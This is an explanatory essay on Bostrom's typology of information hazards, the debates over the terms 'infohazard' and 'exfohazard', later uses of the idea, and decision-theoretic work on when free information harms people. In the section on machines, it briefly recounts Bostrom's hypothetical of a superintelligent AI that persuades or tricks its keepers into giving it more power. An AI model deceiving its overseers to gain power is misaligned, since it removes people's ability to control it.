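# Information hazards: Bostrom's typology of harms from true information and its later use

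## What an information hazard is and where the idea came from

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. The usual example is the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, which could help somebody build the virus, but the term also covers film spoilers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, introduced the term in a paper that sorts such risks into types. People who work on biosecurity, artificial intelligence (AI) and human extinction have since adopted it, though they don't always use it in his sense.

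### The definition and its limits

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Much of the later confusion about the term comes from parts of this dense definition.

Bostrom assumes the common-sense view that there are truths and that people sometimes know some of them, without offering a theory of truth. Although an information hazard must come from true information, false doctrines can still create one through true reports about their content. Suppose a scripture commands its readers to drink sea water. It is true that the scripture contains this command, and a believer who learns this fact and obeys will suffer. Bostrom counts this case as an information hazard.

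The harm may fall on anyone, including the person who learns the information, somebody whom that person then attacks, or a whole society. Nobody has to intend it. A job applicant who loses out to a better-informed rival has been harmed in this sense, even though the rival meant no harm and gained from the outcome. So "harm" here does not mean harm on balance, and the same fact can be a hazard from one person's standpoint and a benefit from another's. Bostrom gives the example of police who learn where a criminal is hiding. He writes that if information enables someone to do harm rightly, the possibility should not count as a risk, but he concedes that there is still an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. Given that concession, unless a speaker makes clear whose harm is at issue, calling a fact an information hazard may mean only that someone would be worse off if it got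 out.

The definition also requires only a risk of harm, and the information need not have spread yet. A blueprint in a locked safe can qualify, because it might leak. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 explainer from a research group that studies threats to humanity's future, explains that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and there is only a vague sense that harm is conceivable, the post recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard". It advises against applying the stronger label to all biological research. This proposal is sensible, because almost any finding could hurt somebody under some circumstances, and a term that applied to all findings could not distinguish between them.

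People often use the term for the information itself. *Information Hazards*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a hazard as "some true information that could harm people". Bostrom defines the hazard as the risk, and the difference matters. The edit history of *Information hazard*, an entry on the main forum of the effective altruism movement, the EA Forum, shows that one editor removed a sentence about "potentially dangerous information" because it misled readers about cases in which the danger comes from drawing attention to something already public. Bostrom gives the example of a country that concentrates its public discussion of defense on viral attacks. Even if the discussion adds no new facts about viruses, an enemy may learn from it which weapons look most promising.

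Bostrom excludes several kinds of harm. He sets aside false information, such as a report that a cancer-causing drug is safe, because many of the ways falsehoods do damage are obvious. He also sets aside speech that does harm simply by being an act, and refers to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied utterances that perform an action. When a dictator gives the order "Invade that country!", thousands may die, but mainly because the soldiers have received an order rather than because of what they have learned about the world. The harm must also run through information in some way. A laptop that breaks on a hard floor is not an information hazard, and a flood that shuts down a useful computer system counts only if the damage then spreads by informational means.

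### A presumption in favor of knowledge

Bostrom begins the paper by observing that hardly anyone today openly defends ignorance as a general policy. He argues that even people who seem to oppose knowledge do not. A creationist who wants evolution out of the schools believes that evolution is false, so he can agree that schools should teach the truth.

Even so, people readily accept many exceptions. Academic journals withhold the names of reviewers. Courts try to keep jurors away from reports that would prejudice them, firms guard their trade secrets, and researchers running drug trials don't tell patients whether they are taking the medicine or a placebo. Voters cast secret ballots. Novelists and puzzle makers depend on their audience not knowing the answer.

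The claim that ignorance sometimes serves people well was never controversial. Bostrom adds that some kinds of information hazard get too little attention relative to their importance, and that a vocabulary would make them easier to notice. He insists that a strong commitment to truth-seeking is compatible with studying these hazards and even requires it, since one might also want to know the truth about how knowledge causes harm.

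Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious the various harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. He writes that one would need to do both before settling on any policy, and he closes by sketching two opposed responses without choosing between them. The typology is therefore best read as a list of possibilities, since naming a type of harm and giving an example does not show that the harm happens often.

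### The paper and the institute behind it

The term was in circulation before 2011, the date many accounts give for it. Draft 1.11 of Bostrom's *Information Hazards* was online by 22 December 2009, and its definition matches the published one word for word. The draft opens with a verse from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow", which is missing from the later version. The finished article appeared in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, volume 10 (2011), pages 44 to 79. Citations vary; the EA Forum entry, for example, first credited a 2009 paper, then switched to 2011, and gives the page numbers as 1 to 35.

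The draft's title page lists Bostrom's affiliation as the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center he founded in November 2005. He directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024, after what the institute described as growing administrative headwinds within the philosophy faculty. Its largest research area was global catastrophe, especially existential risk, meaning any risk that could cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically destroy its potential.

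The center took up information hazards, which include harms as minor as a spoiled football match, partly because the catastrophes that worried it most depend on knowledge. Causing an engineered pandemic, unlike a supervolcanic eruption, requires someone to know how, and scientific research supplies much of that knowledge. Bostrom points out that machines for synthesizing DNA were becoming more capable and more widely available while the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already in the public domain. He makes similar, more speculative remarks about molecular nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. He argues that such dangers can deserve substantial concern even if they are improbable and remote, because the stakes in an existential risk are so extreme.

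The other part concerns the institute's own work. Researchers who study how humanity might end will, if they do the job well, produce descriptions of how to cause it. Bostrom concedes that thinking about existential risk could do more harm than good, because someone who has a good idea will be tempted to share it. He says that "one likes to believe" that such research reduces risk on balance, but he offers no evidence for it.

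### Precursors and neighboring terms

The idea that knowledge can be dangerous is very old, and Bostrom doesn't claim it as his own. In his first footnote, he cites a 1996 book by the literary scholar Roger Shattuck on forbidden knowledge in literature and myth. Elsewhere he mentions Medusa and the evil eye, where merely seeing or being seen causes harm. Such stories give little help to a scientist deciding whether to publish.

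A more direct forerunner is Bill Joy, a computer scientist who in 2000 called on researchers to give up certain lines of work in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology because of the dangers he foresaw. Bostrom cites him, again in a footnote, as a well-known example of someone who takes the harms of discovery seriously and draws a practical conclusion. Unlike Joy, Bostrom offers a classification rather than a recommendation, and he applies it to trivial and catastrophic harms alike. The term "information hazard" therefore doesn't indicate severity, and it covers a spoiler in the same sense as a weapon design.

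People who handle sensitive research use their own terms for parts of the same problem. Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. For example, a study of how a virus escapes a vaccine could help both vaccine makers and attackers. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. The more a dangerous technique depends on tacit knowledge, the less someone can learn from a published recipe. Managed access means releasing information only to vetted people, a middle option between full publication and secrecy.

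### Two meanings of "infohazard"

Writers online soon shortened the term to "infohazard", which also came to mean, more narrowly, information that harms the person who learns it. In *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, posted on LessWrong on 2 February 2020, Georgia Ray (2020) asked people to keep the two meanings apart. She had heard "infohazard" used in Bostrom's sense in discussions of dual-use biology, and in other conversations for things that hurt the person who knows them, such as, in a mild case, a catchy tune that gets stuck in one's head. She proposed "cognitohazard" for the narrower meaning.

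That word came from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project, and fiction probably explains much of the narrowing. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image kills whoever looks at it. One participant in a later LessWrong discussion had seen "infohazard" mainly in fiction, where it meant knowledge that harms the knower, and doubted that LessWrong could change the association.

Convergence Analysis took Bostrom's side more firmly in an explainer dated 18 February 2020, sixteen days after Ray's post. It called the narrow use of the term a misunderstanding or misuse, arguing that harm to the knower is only a subset of information hazards and that the most important cases usually harm other people. Bostrom's list includes examples of this subset, such as spoilers and bad news, but has no single name for it.

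Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, proposed reserving the word "infohazard" for information that its hearer would rather not receive. He made the proposal in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, a post of 15 July 2022, where he asks the reader to imagine a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it would not hurt the average person and might even benefit them, since they could use the secret or sell it, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. Someone who withholds a spoiler, by contrast, is protecting the listener. Yudkowsky worried that "infohazard" had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from its narrow use, and that these would now attach to much more ordinary dangers.

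Having two words is useful in practice because a warning label protects against one kind of harm but not the other. A reader who doesn't want a spoiler can see the label and look away, but the same label on a bomb recipe would attract people who want to build a bomb.

Few respondents disputed the distinction, but several disputed the remedy. Some held that Bostrom's paper had already established the meaning, and that the collective sense was more important and more common, so the rarer idea should get the new name. Another objection concerned the breadth of Bostrom's definition. A leader who has behaved badly could call the facts about his conduct an infohazard. He would be technically right, because disclosure would harm him, but his listeners would think he meant information that everyone should want suppressed.

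Yudkowsky at first favored "sociohazard" for information that endangers others. In an edit to the post, he said he preferred a reader's suggestion, "outfohazard", which he changed to "exfohazard" in a further edit. The edits are undated, but LessWrong lists posts with "exfohazards" in their titles from 25 December 2022 and 19 December 2023. Of two readers who later reviewed *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, one used "exfohazard" a lot. The other had never come across it and reported that people in biodefense still occasionally said "infohazard" in the original, broader sense.

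## Bostrom's classification, type by type

Bostrom classifies information hazards both by how the information reaches people, which he calls the mode of transfer, and by the kind of harm that follows, which he calls the effect. If a spy steals the blueprint of a bomb, the theft creates a data hazard by mode, because a blueprint is specific and detailed, and an enemy hazard by effect, because it strengthens a hostile power. He combines the two schemes to classify hazards in more detail than either would allow alone.

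### The six modes of transfer

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the design of a thermonuclear weapon. Such details are dangerous because they let someone skip work that would otherwise take years or that they could not do at all.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. The danger depends on who hears the idea, since a team with good physicists may need nothing more to work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, because once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows that one can be built.

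In biology, the people most likely to have dangerous ideas may be those working on defense. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on the EA Forum, point out that attackers may have trouble coming up with workable plans. Biosecurity researchers are often better educated or more creative than most bad actors, and there are probably many more of them, though that is only a reasonable guess. They imagine a researcher publishing a paper on weaknesses in a country's water supply, and terrorists reading it and acting on it.

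An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if these are already public. Bostrom explains that an attacker must search through countless ways to do harm, most of them ineffective, and that finding the effective ones takes time and money. Defenders carry out much the same search when they look for their own weak points. If they discuss the results in public, the attacker can start from those results.

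Suppose, for illustration, that the open literature describes a thousand methods of attack, of which ten would work well. An attacker who tries them at random will need about ninety tries, on average, to find a good one. If a public report on national vulnerabilities discusses only twenty methods, including all ten good ones, and he chooses from those, he will need about two. The report helps him even though every method was already public and it adds no technical facts about any of them. Bostrom concludes from this kind of reasoning that the better defenders get at concentrating on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy. He also rejects the common argument that further discussion of a published idea can do no harm. Discussion makes the idea more salient, and he suggests the amount of "buzz" around an idea as one sign of its potential.

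An EA Forum post, *Countermeasures and substitution effects in biosecurity*, follows the process further. An adversary with no prior interest in a weapon sees defenders studying it and starts to develop it. The defenders may find a countermeasure, but the adversary is now working in that area and can move on to a variant. The adversary may also finish the weapon before the countermeasure is ready. A terrorist would probably then use it at once, whereas a state might store it, leaving some risk of accident or war until the countermeasure arrives.

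The same problem can remain even when sensitive material is deliberately hidden. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes tests of AI systems on sensitive subjects in which the answers are cryptographically scrambled but the questions remain readable. The questions may still show which topics experts consider dangerous. Scrambling some of them as well would complicate the scheme and might focus attention on those left readable. The paper also quotes a statement that certain non-state actors put effort into biological weapons only after "the enemy drew their attention to them" by repeatedly expressing worries in public. If the statement is accurate, public warnings have drawn attention to a danger in this way at least once, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

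Silence can also fail, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The example is memorable but weak evidence, because people are unlikely to think of a book that a government suppressed successfully.

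With a template hazard, people pick up a pattern rather than a statement. A company may copy a rival's unwritten way of organizing its work, and people often adopt the habits of those around them without noticing. In his formal definition, Bostrom says that presenting a template enables "distinctive modes of information transfer", but the reader has to work out from the examples what a template is.

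A signaling hazard comes from what an act or statement reveals about the person behind it. People give to the poor partly to look generous, and make patriotic remarks partly to show loyalty. Such signals can also do harm, and Bostrom's main example is a research topic that attracts cranks. Outsiders often can't judge the work itself, so they may judge a researcher by who else studies the topic, and a serious academic who takes it up risks looking like a crank.

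Bostrom distinguishes two harms in this situation. The researcher's reputation suffers undeservedly, and society is harmed because the ablest people and their sponsors move to more respectable fields, leaving an important question to others. Some may stay but protect themselves with heavy formalism or expensive equipment, which cranks find hard to imitate, even where a plainer method would work better. Each able researcher who leaves presumably also raises the proportion of cranks among those who remain, so that working on the topic reflects worse on the next researcher, though Bostrom does not mention this feedback. He names no field in which any of this has happened. The case fits his definition because it is true that the researcher works on the topic, although the harm comes from a false conclusion that observers draw from this fact.

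An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented. A vivid description of an event can trigger mental processes that a dry account would not, even when both contain the same facts. Changing the wording can therefore reduce the risk without changing the content.

### The list by effect

The classification by effect has 27 entries in six groups, and some entries are subtypes of others. The table below lists them all, with the six modes in the top row.

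| Group | Types | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Modes of transfer | Data, idea, attention, template, signaling, evocation | |
| Adversarial risks | Competitiveness | Enemy, intellectual property, commitment, knowing-too-much |
| Risks to social organization and markets | Norm | Information asymmetry, unveiling, recognition |
| Risks of irrationality and error | Ideological, distraction and temptation, role model, biasing, de-biasing, neuropsychological, information-burying | |
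| Risks to valuable states and activities | Psychological reaction | Disappointment, spoiler, mindset |
| | Belief-constituted value | |
| | (Mixed) | Embarrassment |
| Risks from information technology systems | Information system | Infrastructure failure, infrastructure misuse, artificial intelligence |
| Risks from development | Development | |

### Enemies and rivals

An enemy hazard exists when information strengthens an enemy or potential enemy. A burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when it will be home is more likely to succeed. Armies camouflage their troops and run counter-intelligence to keep useful information from their enemies.

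A country can also create an enemy hazard through its own research. Bostrom mentions electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. The United States depends on electronics more than its adversaries do, so inventing such a weapon might leave it worse off if they later copied it.

Bostrom also argues that a country with a large military lead may be better off slowing down even when a new weapon would not favor its enemies in particular. Secrets might leak faster as the gap between two countries widens, so that the leader can never stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. Faster invention would then hurry both countries toward more destructive weapons without lengthening the lead. If there is also a point beyond which a kind of weapon can hardly improve, the leader will reach it first and the follower will then catch up. On these assumptions, the leader should advance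 as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about leaks, which Bostrom offers only as a possibility. He also describes the opposite strategy, in which a leader accepts that its discoveries will leak and stays ahead by steadily producing new ones.

A competitiveness hazard arises when a rival gains from what he learns, even if he isn't hostile. Bostrom calls it an intellectual property hazard when a company acquires another firm's secrets by taking its products apart or hiring away its staff. Two other types in this group concern what a person himself knows. In a commitment hazard, the knowledge weakens his ability to make a believable commitment, and in a knowing-too-much hazard, it makes him a target.

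### Norms and social fictions

Some social norms work only because people expect others to follow them. A norm hazard is the risk that information will disrupt those expectations for the worse. In some cases, it doesn't matter which norm people follow as long as they all follow the same one, as with driving on the right or the left. In other cases, one stable pattern is much better than another. Honest and trusting people may do best where corruption is low, but others take advantage of them where it is high.

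True information can push a society from a better pattern of behavior to a worse one. For example, officials in a town might refuse bribes partly because they believe their colleagues do too. If an accurate report then shows that bribery is more common than anyone thought, some honest officials may see no point in holding out, so bribery increases further. The report may still have been worth publishing, since exposure is also how towns get rid of corrupt officials.

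Bostrom applies the term "norm hazard" very broadly. He treats money as a bundle of norms and counts counterfeiting as a norm hazard, but a forged banknote misinforms the person who accepts it, so the example fits poorly with a definition restricted to true information. He also mentions the conservative fear that merely questioning one norm may weaken the authority of the rest. If the type extends that far, anyone could invoke it against almost any criticism of a custom.

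The same group includes information asymmetry hazard, where a market suffers because one side of a deal knows more than the other, and unveiling hazard, where information removes the shared ignorance that a market or policy depended on.

A recognition hazard is the risk that a fact many people know separately will become common knowledge or force a public acknowledgement. Philosophers and game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Bostrom gives the example of two gentlemen in a small room when one of them breaks wind. Both know what has happened, and each may know that the other knows, but they can still avoid embarrassment if neither acknowledges it. The culprit might remark, after a pause, that the room seems overheated, which gives his companion an excuse to open the window. If a third person then named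 the real reason aloud, neither man would learn anything new, but they could no longer keep up the pretense.

### Irrationality and error

The hazards in this group require somebody to be mistaken or less than perfectly rational. An ideological hazard arises when an idea interacts with other ideas, in a given social setting, and leads to harm that nobody need intend. One example is the believer who drinks sea water because his scripture commands it. He comes to harm because he combines a true fact about the text with the false belief that the text is always right. Bostrom contrasts this case with the idea of a nuclear bomb, which also becomes dangerous only in combination with other beliefs, but those are beliefs about physics and technology that a builder needs to get right.

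Anyone who calls something an ideological hazard has therefore taken a position on who is mistaken. Bostrom notes that ideology helped the American civil rights movement push back racial discrimination, and that complete abolition is a radical idea where slavery is the status quo. He knows of no simple test for telling good ideologies from bad ones. He adds that the best response may be to provide more information, since the danger often lies in partial knowledge.

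A biasing hazard is the risk that true information will trigger or strengthen a bias. Bostrom cites an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated how many countries there are in Africa. Those who saw a higher number tended to give a higher estimate, although the number was obviously irrelevant. A conceited person who does well on a trivia quiz may become more conceited. Even a course on human biases can give a clever student new ways to dismiss objections to what he already believes.

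A de-biasing hazard arises when information does harm by weakening a useful bias. People who overrate their abilities may be happier, and their confidence may persuade others to hire or vote for them. Entrepreneurs, inventors and young academics may enter their fields only because they overestimate their chances. If society gains more from their efforts than it loses from their failures, accurate advice about the odds could leave it worse off. Bostrom does not try to show that society does gain more than it loses. Because information can do harm either by strengthening a bias (a biasing hazard) or by weakening one, these two categories cannot be used to predict harm without a further claim about the particular bias.

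An information-burying hazard exists because people have limited time to search. Lawyers who must hand over an incriminating document sometimes deliver it with so many irrelevant files that the other side can't find it before the trial. Each file may be genuine and harmless on its own. The harm comes from the number of files, so inspecting them one at a time wouldn't reveal the hazard.

Distraction and temptation hazards include an advertising jingle that gets stuck in one's head and a loving description of a fine wine that reaches a recovering alcoholic. Role model hazard is the risk that bad examples will corrupt people. Bostrom mentions the Werther effect, in which a publicized suicide leads to copycat suicides. Neuropsychological hazard covers harm that arises from the particular way human brains are built. In 1997, a flashing explosion in a Japanese cartoon caused mild symptoms in 5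 to 10 percent of viewers and sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance, though Bostrom notes that some of those affected may have been suffering from mass hysteria. A flashing light is neither true nor false, so it is hard to see how this case meets his definition of an information hazard.

### Harm to states of mind and to the value of a life

A psychological reaction hazard is the risk that information will make its recipient feel worse, and it includes disappointment at bad news, spoiled endings and lasting changes of mindset. Belief-constituted value hazard arises because, according to some theories, how well a person's life goes depends partly on what people know, so information could make a life worse without affecting how anyone feels. For example, if a stranger secretly reads someone's diary and never mentions it, the writer suffers no distress, but she has lost something if privacy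 is part of a good life.

Whether any hazards of this type exist depends on the theory of well-being. If well-being consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience, there are none. If it consists of getting what one wants, then information about a subject is such a hazard for anyone who has a basic wish not to know about it. Similar reasoning can also favor knowledge, since Bostrom allows that life in a fool's paradise might be pleasant and still go badly. No survey or experiment could settle how common these hazards are, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what makes a life good.

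Embarrassment hazard has its own row, marked "mixed", because it combines distress with damage to reputation and competitive position. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American monetary policy. After the committee decided to publish detailed transcripts of its meetings, its members seem to have voiced less dissent, and the quality of debate appears to have fallen. This is one of the few entries for which he offers a measured effect on an institution.

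### Machines and technical progress

An information system hazard is the risk that some input or interaction will make a computer or network behave harmfully. In an infrastructure failure hazard, the system malfunctions, as when corrupted software disrupts a financial market. In an infrastructure misuse hazard, the system works as designed but serves a harmful purpose.

Bostrom's example of misuse is a government database that collects vast amounts of information about citizens. Even if the present government is trustworthy, a later one will inherit the system. A worse government abroad may also see the database as an inspiring precedent, which he labels an idea hazard and an attention hazard, or as a justification for building its own, which he labels a norm hazard. This is one of the few places where he applies both schemes to a single case.

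Bostrom then defines two types of hazard from autonomous machines. A robot hazard comes mainly from a machine's physical capabilities, as with a vehicle that can launch missiles on its own initiative. An artificial intelligence hazard comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication, rather than from any physical equipment it controls at the start. He imagines a machine far more intelligent than people that can communicate only by text but persuades or tricks its keepers into giving it more power.

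A development hazard is the risk that progress in some field will create capabilities that lead to harm, regardless of any existing rivalries. Many of the physicists whose work led to the atomic bombs had entered the field for the joy of discovery, and found themselves complicit in the deaths of perhaps 200,000 people. Bostrom also includes the earlier basic research in quantum and particle physics that laid the foundations for the bomb project, and even medical advances that save infants, since they could contribute to overpopulation. He adds that a development hazard does not make a development bad on balance. Without that qualification, the category would amount to an objection to nearly all technical progress.

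Bostrom acknowledges that the line between development hazards and enemy hazards is vague. A new technology is an enemy hazard if the worry is that it will help a particular enemy more than it helps us, and a development hazard if almost anyone might abuse it or it is likely to cause a severe accident. Many weapons would qualify as both.

### A copied crime under both schemes

Suppose a newspaper prints an accurate and vivid account of a robbery, and a month later two readers commit similar robberies. The report may be a hazard in several modes at once. It was a data hazard if it described the method in detail, or an idea hazard if it only made known that such a robbery can succeed. It was an attention hazard if the front page singled out this crime among the many that readers had already heard of. It was a template hazard if the readers took the robber as a model. Signaling was also involved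 if a reader who envied the robber's reputation for daring robbed someone to show the same quality. The report's vividness was an evocation hazard if a flat summary would have left both readers unmoved.

Classified by effect, the report is most obviously a role model hazard, since its bad example influenced readers for the worse. But if one of them had already decided to rob somebody and took only the method from the report, enemy hazard fits his case better. The report might also convince other people that crime is rewarded and honesty is foolish (norm hazard), lead them to overestimate their own danger (biasing hazard), and distress the victim's family (psychological reaction hazard). Any detail the reporter invented falls outside the classification, which covers only true information, even if that detail did more to inspire the robberies than everything else in the article.

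Separating the modes is useful because an editor can respond to each with a different change to the report. He can leave out the method, move the story to an inside page, say less about the robber or write more plainly, and may not need to do all four. But he can't tell from the classification alone which change would have prevented the later robberies. He would have to know what the two readers took from the article, or compare many reports of different kinds with what happened afterward.

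### The classification as a classification

Bostrom's types overlap by design. For example, a commitment hazard can also be an enemy hazard. He describes role model influence as a special case of neuropsychological hazard and also as a template hazard, and he calls spoilers a special kind of disappointment. Yet his table lists role model hazards separately from neuropsychological hazards, and spoilers separately from disappointment. This overlap matters less in a checklist of neglected risks, which is closer to what Bostrom set out to write, than it would in a scheme for counting cases. There it would be a serious fault, because one event could fall under half a dozen types.

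The overlap arises partly because neither scheme follows a single principle. Among the modes, data hazards and idea hazards differ in their level of detail, attention hazards depend on how prominent already public information becomes, and evocation hazards depend on style. Among the groups of effect, some are defined by what is harmed, such as a market or a state of mind, while irrationality and error are conditions that make harm possible, and development is a source of danger. A single case can therefore fit several types.

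The text also doesn't fully match the table. Bostrom says that five sections will set out the effects, but there are six. He discusses enemy hazard and competitiveness hazard as alternatives, while the table lists enemy hazard as a subtype of competitiveness hazard. He defines robot hazard in the text but leaves it out of the table.

Bostrom's table lists artificial intelligence hazard under information systems, but in the text he says he will not count it there, apart from special cases such as a computer virus that infects an AI. He thinks the risks from intelligence in general are too varied for the category to be illuminating. These risks can still count as development hazards, like those of any other dangerous technology. The mismatch was not a last-minute slip, since it already appears in the table of his 2009 draft.

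Readers who rely on the table will miss the exclusion. The LessWrong entry on information hazards reproduces the table and uses artificial intelligence hazard as its sample subtype, but omits the qualification. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) starts from the same definition and classifies dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and when. His causes include sabotage, design mistakes and a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware. These may be real dangers, but the last does not involve the spread of true information.

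Other writers have kept the general idea but dropped most of the types. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) repeats Bostrom's definition and uses "information hazards" as the heading for one class of harm, in which a language model leaks or correctly infers sensitive information such as private data. The paper does not use any of his 27 effects as a category.

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, reduced Bostrom's list to three types and matched each to the attackers it would help. The paper covers machine-learning research that could help people fake audio, video or text. A product hazard, which they added, is finished software that even an unskilled or half-hearted attacker can use. A data hazard, such as published code or a trained model, helps people who have some technical ability but no access to first-rate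 researchers. An attention hazard matters most for people who had not realized the technology could serve their purposes.

This version is much less complete but easier to use, because a researcher can ask who is likely to misuse the work and what those people still lack. Ovadya and Whittlestone also point out that the remedies can conflict. Caution in talking to journalists about voice cloning may keep the idea from criminals, but public concern may be what pushes telephone companies to make caller numbers harder to fake, which would make cloned voices less useful to criminals. Bostrom's list can help someone notice both considerations but not weigh them against each other.

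Bostrom's classification does not rank the types by frequency or severity. Its six modes and 27 effects make 162 possible pairs, but Bostrom discusses only a handful, so a reader can't tell which of the others ever occur.

Bostrom's catalogue can show that true information sometimes causes harm, since one coherent example is enough to refute the claim that it never does. Its list of mechanisms can also give researchers hypotheses to test. The examples cannot support an estimate of how often such harms occur, because they range from published experiments to thought experiments and a family story about a football match. Bostrom says in a footnote that he wants to illuminate a conceptual landscape rather than account for particular events in detail. The length of the list is not evidence of frequency either. Someone could also list 27 ways in which ignorance does harm, and comparing the two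 lists would not settle whether a given fact should be published.

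## Theory: when more information makes people worse off

Decision theory provides a baseline for judging Bostrom's examples. Under certain assumptions, accepting free information never makes a person worse off on average. If information does make people worse off on average, at least one of those assumptions must fail, and knowing which one often suggests a remedy.

### Good's theorem

I. J. Good, a British statistician, published the standard proof in 1967. Ramsey (1990) had already proved the result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published sixty years after his death. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper as another forerunner.

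Good considers one person who assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each outcome, a number that measures how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When she learns something, she replaces each probability with the probability conditional on what she has learned. Philosophers call this conditionalization, and someone who reasons this way is a Bayesian.

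A farmer must choose a crop for a season that is equally likely to be wet or dry. Rice is worth 10 to her in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while millet is worth 6 either way. Without a forecast, she expects 5 from rice and 6 from millet, so she plants millet. She then gets a free forecast that is right 80 percent of the time in both wet and dry years. If it predicts a wet year, rice is worth 8 on average, so she switches to it. If it predicts a dry year, she stays with millet and gets 6. The two predictions are equally likely, so she now expects 7, up from 6. A forecast that was right only 55 percent of the time would never change her choice, so it would neither help nor harm her.

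The general proof compares two ways of taking an average. Without the forecast, she has to pick one crop for every possible prediction, so she gets the largest of the averages. With it, she can pick the best crop for each prediction and then average the results. If P(e) is the probability of learning e, and U(a, e) is the expected utility of act a once she has learned e, then:

max over a of Σ P(e) × U(a, e) ≤ Σ P(e) × max over a of U(a, e)

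The right side can't be smaller, because she could always choose the same act whatever she learned. It is larger if she has some chance of learning something that makes another act strictly better.

This claim concerns what she expects beforehand, by her own probabilities, and she can still be unlucky. In a dry year, the forecast wrongly predicts rain one time in five, and she then plants rice and gets nothing, so her average in dry years falls from 6 to 4.8. A neighbor who already knew that the year would be dry would help her by hiding the forecast, although he could also tell her what he knew. Withholding a genuine but misleading report is therefore consistent with Good's result, provided that the person withholding it knows more than the person he is protecting.

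The proof assumes that the farmer has a definite probability for each state, maximizes expected utility, and is sure that she will update correctly. Her aims must stay the same between the forecast and the planting. Getting the forecast must involve no expense, effort or distress, and it must not change the weather or how other people treat her. A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion Good is usually taken to have proved "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Some of the conditions can be loosened. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that the result still holds when the evidence shifts a person's confidence without making her certain of anything.

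### One person alone

Ordinary people probably violate the assumption about updating more often than any of the others. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that someone who is unsure whether she will update by conditionalization may be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. In the earlier example of a forecast that is right 55 percent of the time, suppose the farmer thinks there is an even chance that she will overreact to a prediction of rain and plant rice. The forecast then lowers her expected utility from 6 to 5.875, whereas a farmer who was sure to update correctly would lose nothing. Many of Bostrom's biasing hazards have this form, since a person who can foresee her own bias has a reason to avoid information that triggers it.

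In other exceptions, the person still updates on new information but evaluates risks differently. Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that, given certain assumptions about how people plan ahead, anyone who departs from expected utility will sometimes want to avoid free information. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended one such departure, in which a person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. The person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by some function of the probability of getting at least that much, such as its square, rather than by the probability itself.

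A farmer who squares probabilities in this way values millet at 6, as before. If the 80 percent forecast predicts rain, she values rice at 0.8² × 10, or 6.4, so she will plant it. But before she hears the forecast, the plan of listening and then choosing gives her a 90 percent chance of at least 6 and a 40 percent chance of 4 more. She values that plan at 0.9² × 6 + 0.4² × 4, or 5.5. She would rather not hear the forecast, because acting on it carries a one-in-ten chance of ending up with nothing, which she minds more than an expected-utility maximizer would. If she could bind herself to plant millet whatever she heard, the forecast would do her no harm. Buchak accepts that such a person may rationally decline evidence. A defender of expected utility could reply that the problem lies in her preferences rather than in the forecast.

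More information can also make people worse off when they lack definite probabilities. Suppose that a fair coin has landed out of sight, and that an obscure company's shares either rose or fell yesterday. A woman has no idea how likely the rise was, so she treats every probability from 0 to 1 as open. She can take a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails, which is worth 1 to her on average. Before she decides, somebody offers to tell her whether the two events "matched", meaning heads with a rise or tails with a fall. If they matched, the chance of heads becomes the chance that the shares rose, and if they didn't, it becomes the chance that the shares fell. Either chance could be anything. If she judges bets by the worst probability she considers open, she will refuse this one whichever answer she gets. She can foresee this, so she does better to take the bet without hearing the answer.

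This loss of precision is called dilation. Grünwald and Halpern show in *When Ignorance is Bliss* how ignoring information avoids it. *Can free evidence be bad?* concludes that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how to act on them. The paper concedes that much depends on how one handles a series of choices, and that its own approach may be controversial.

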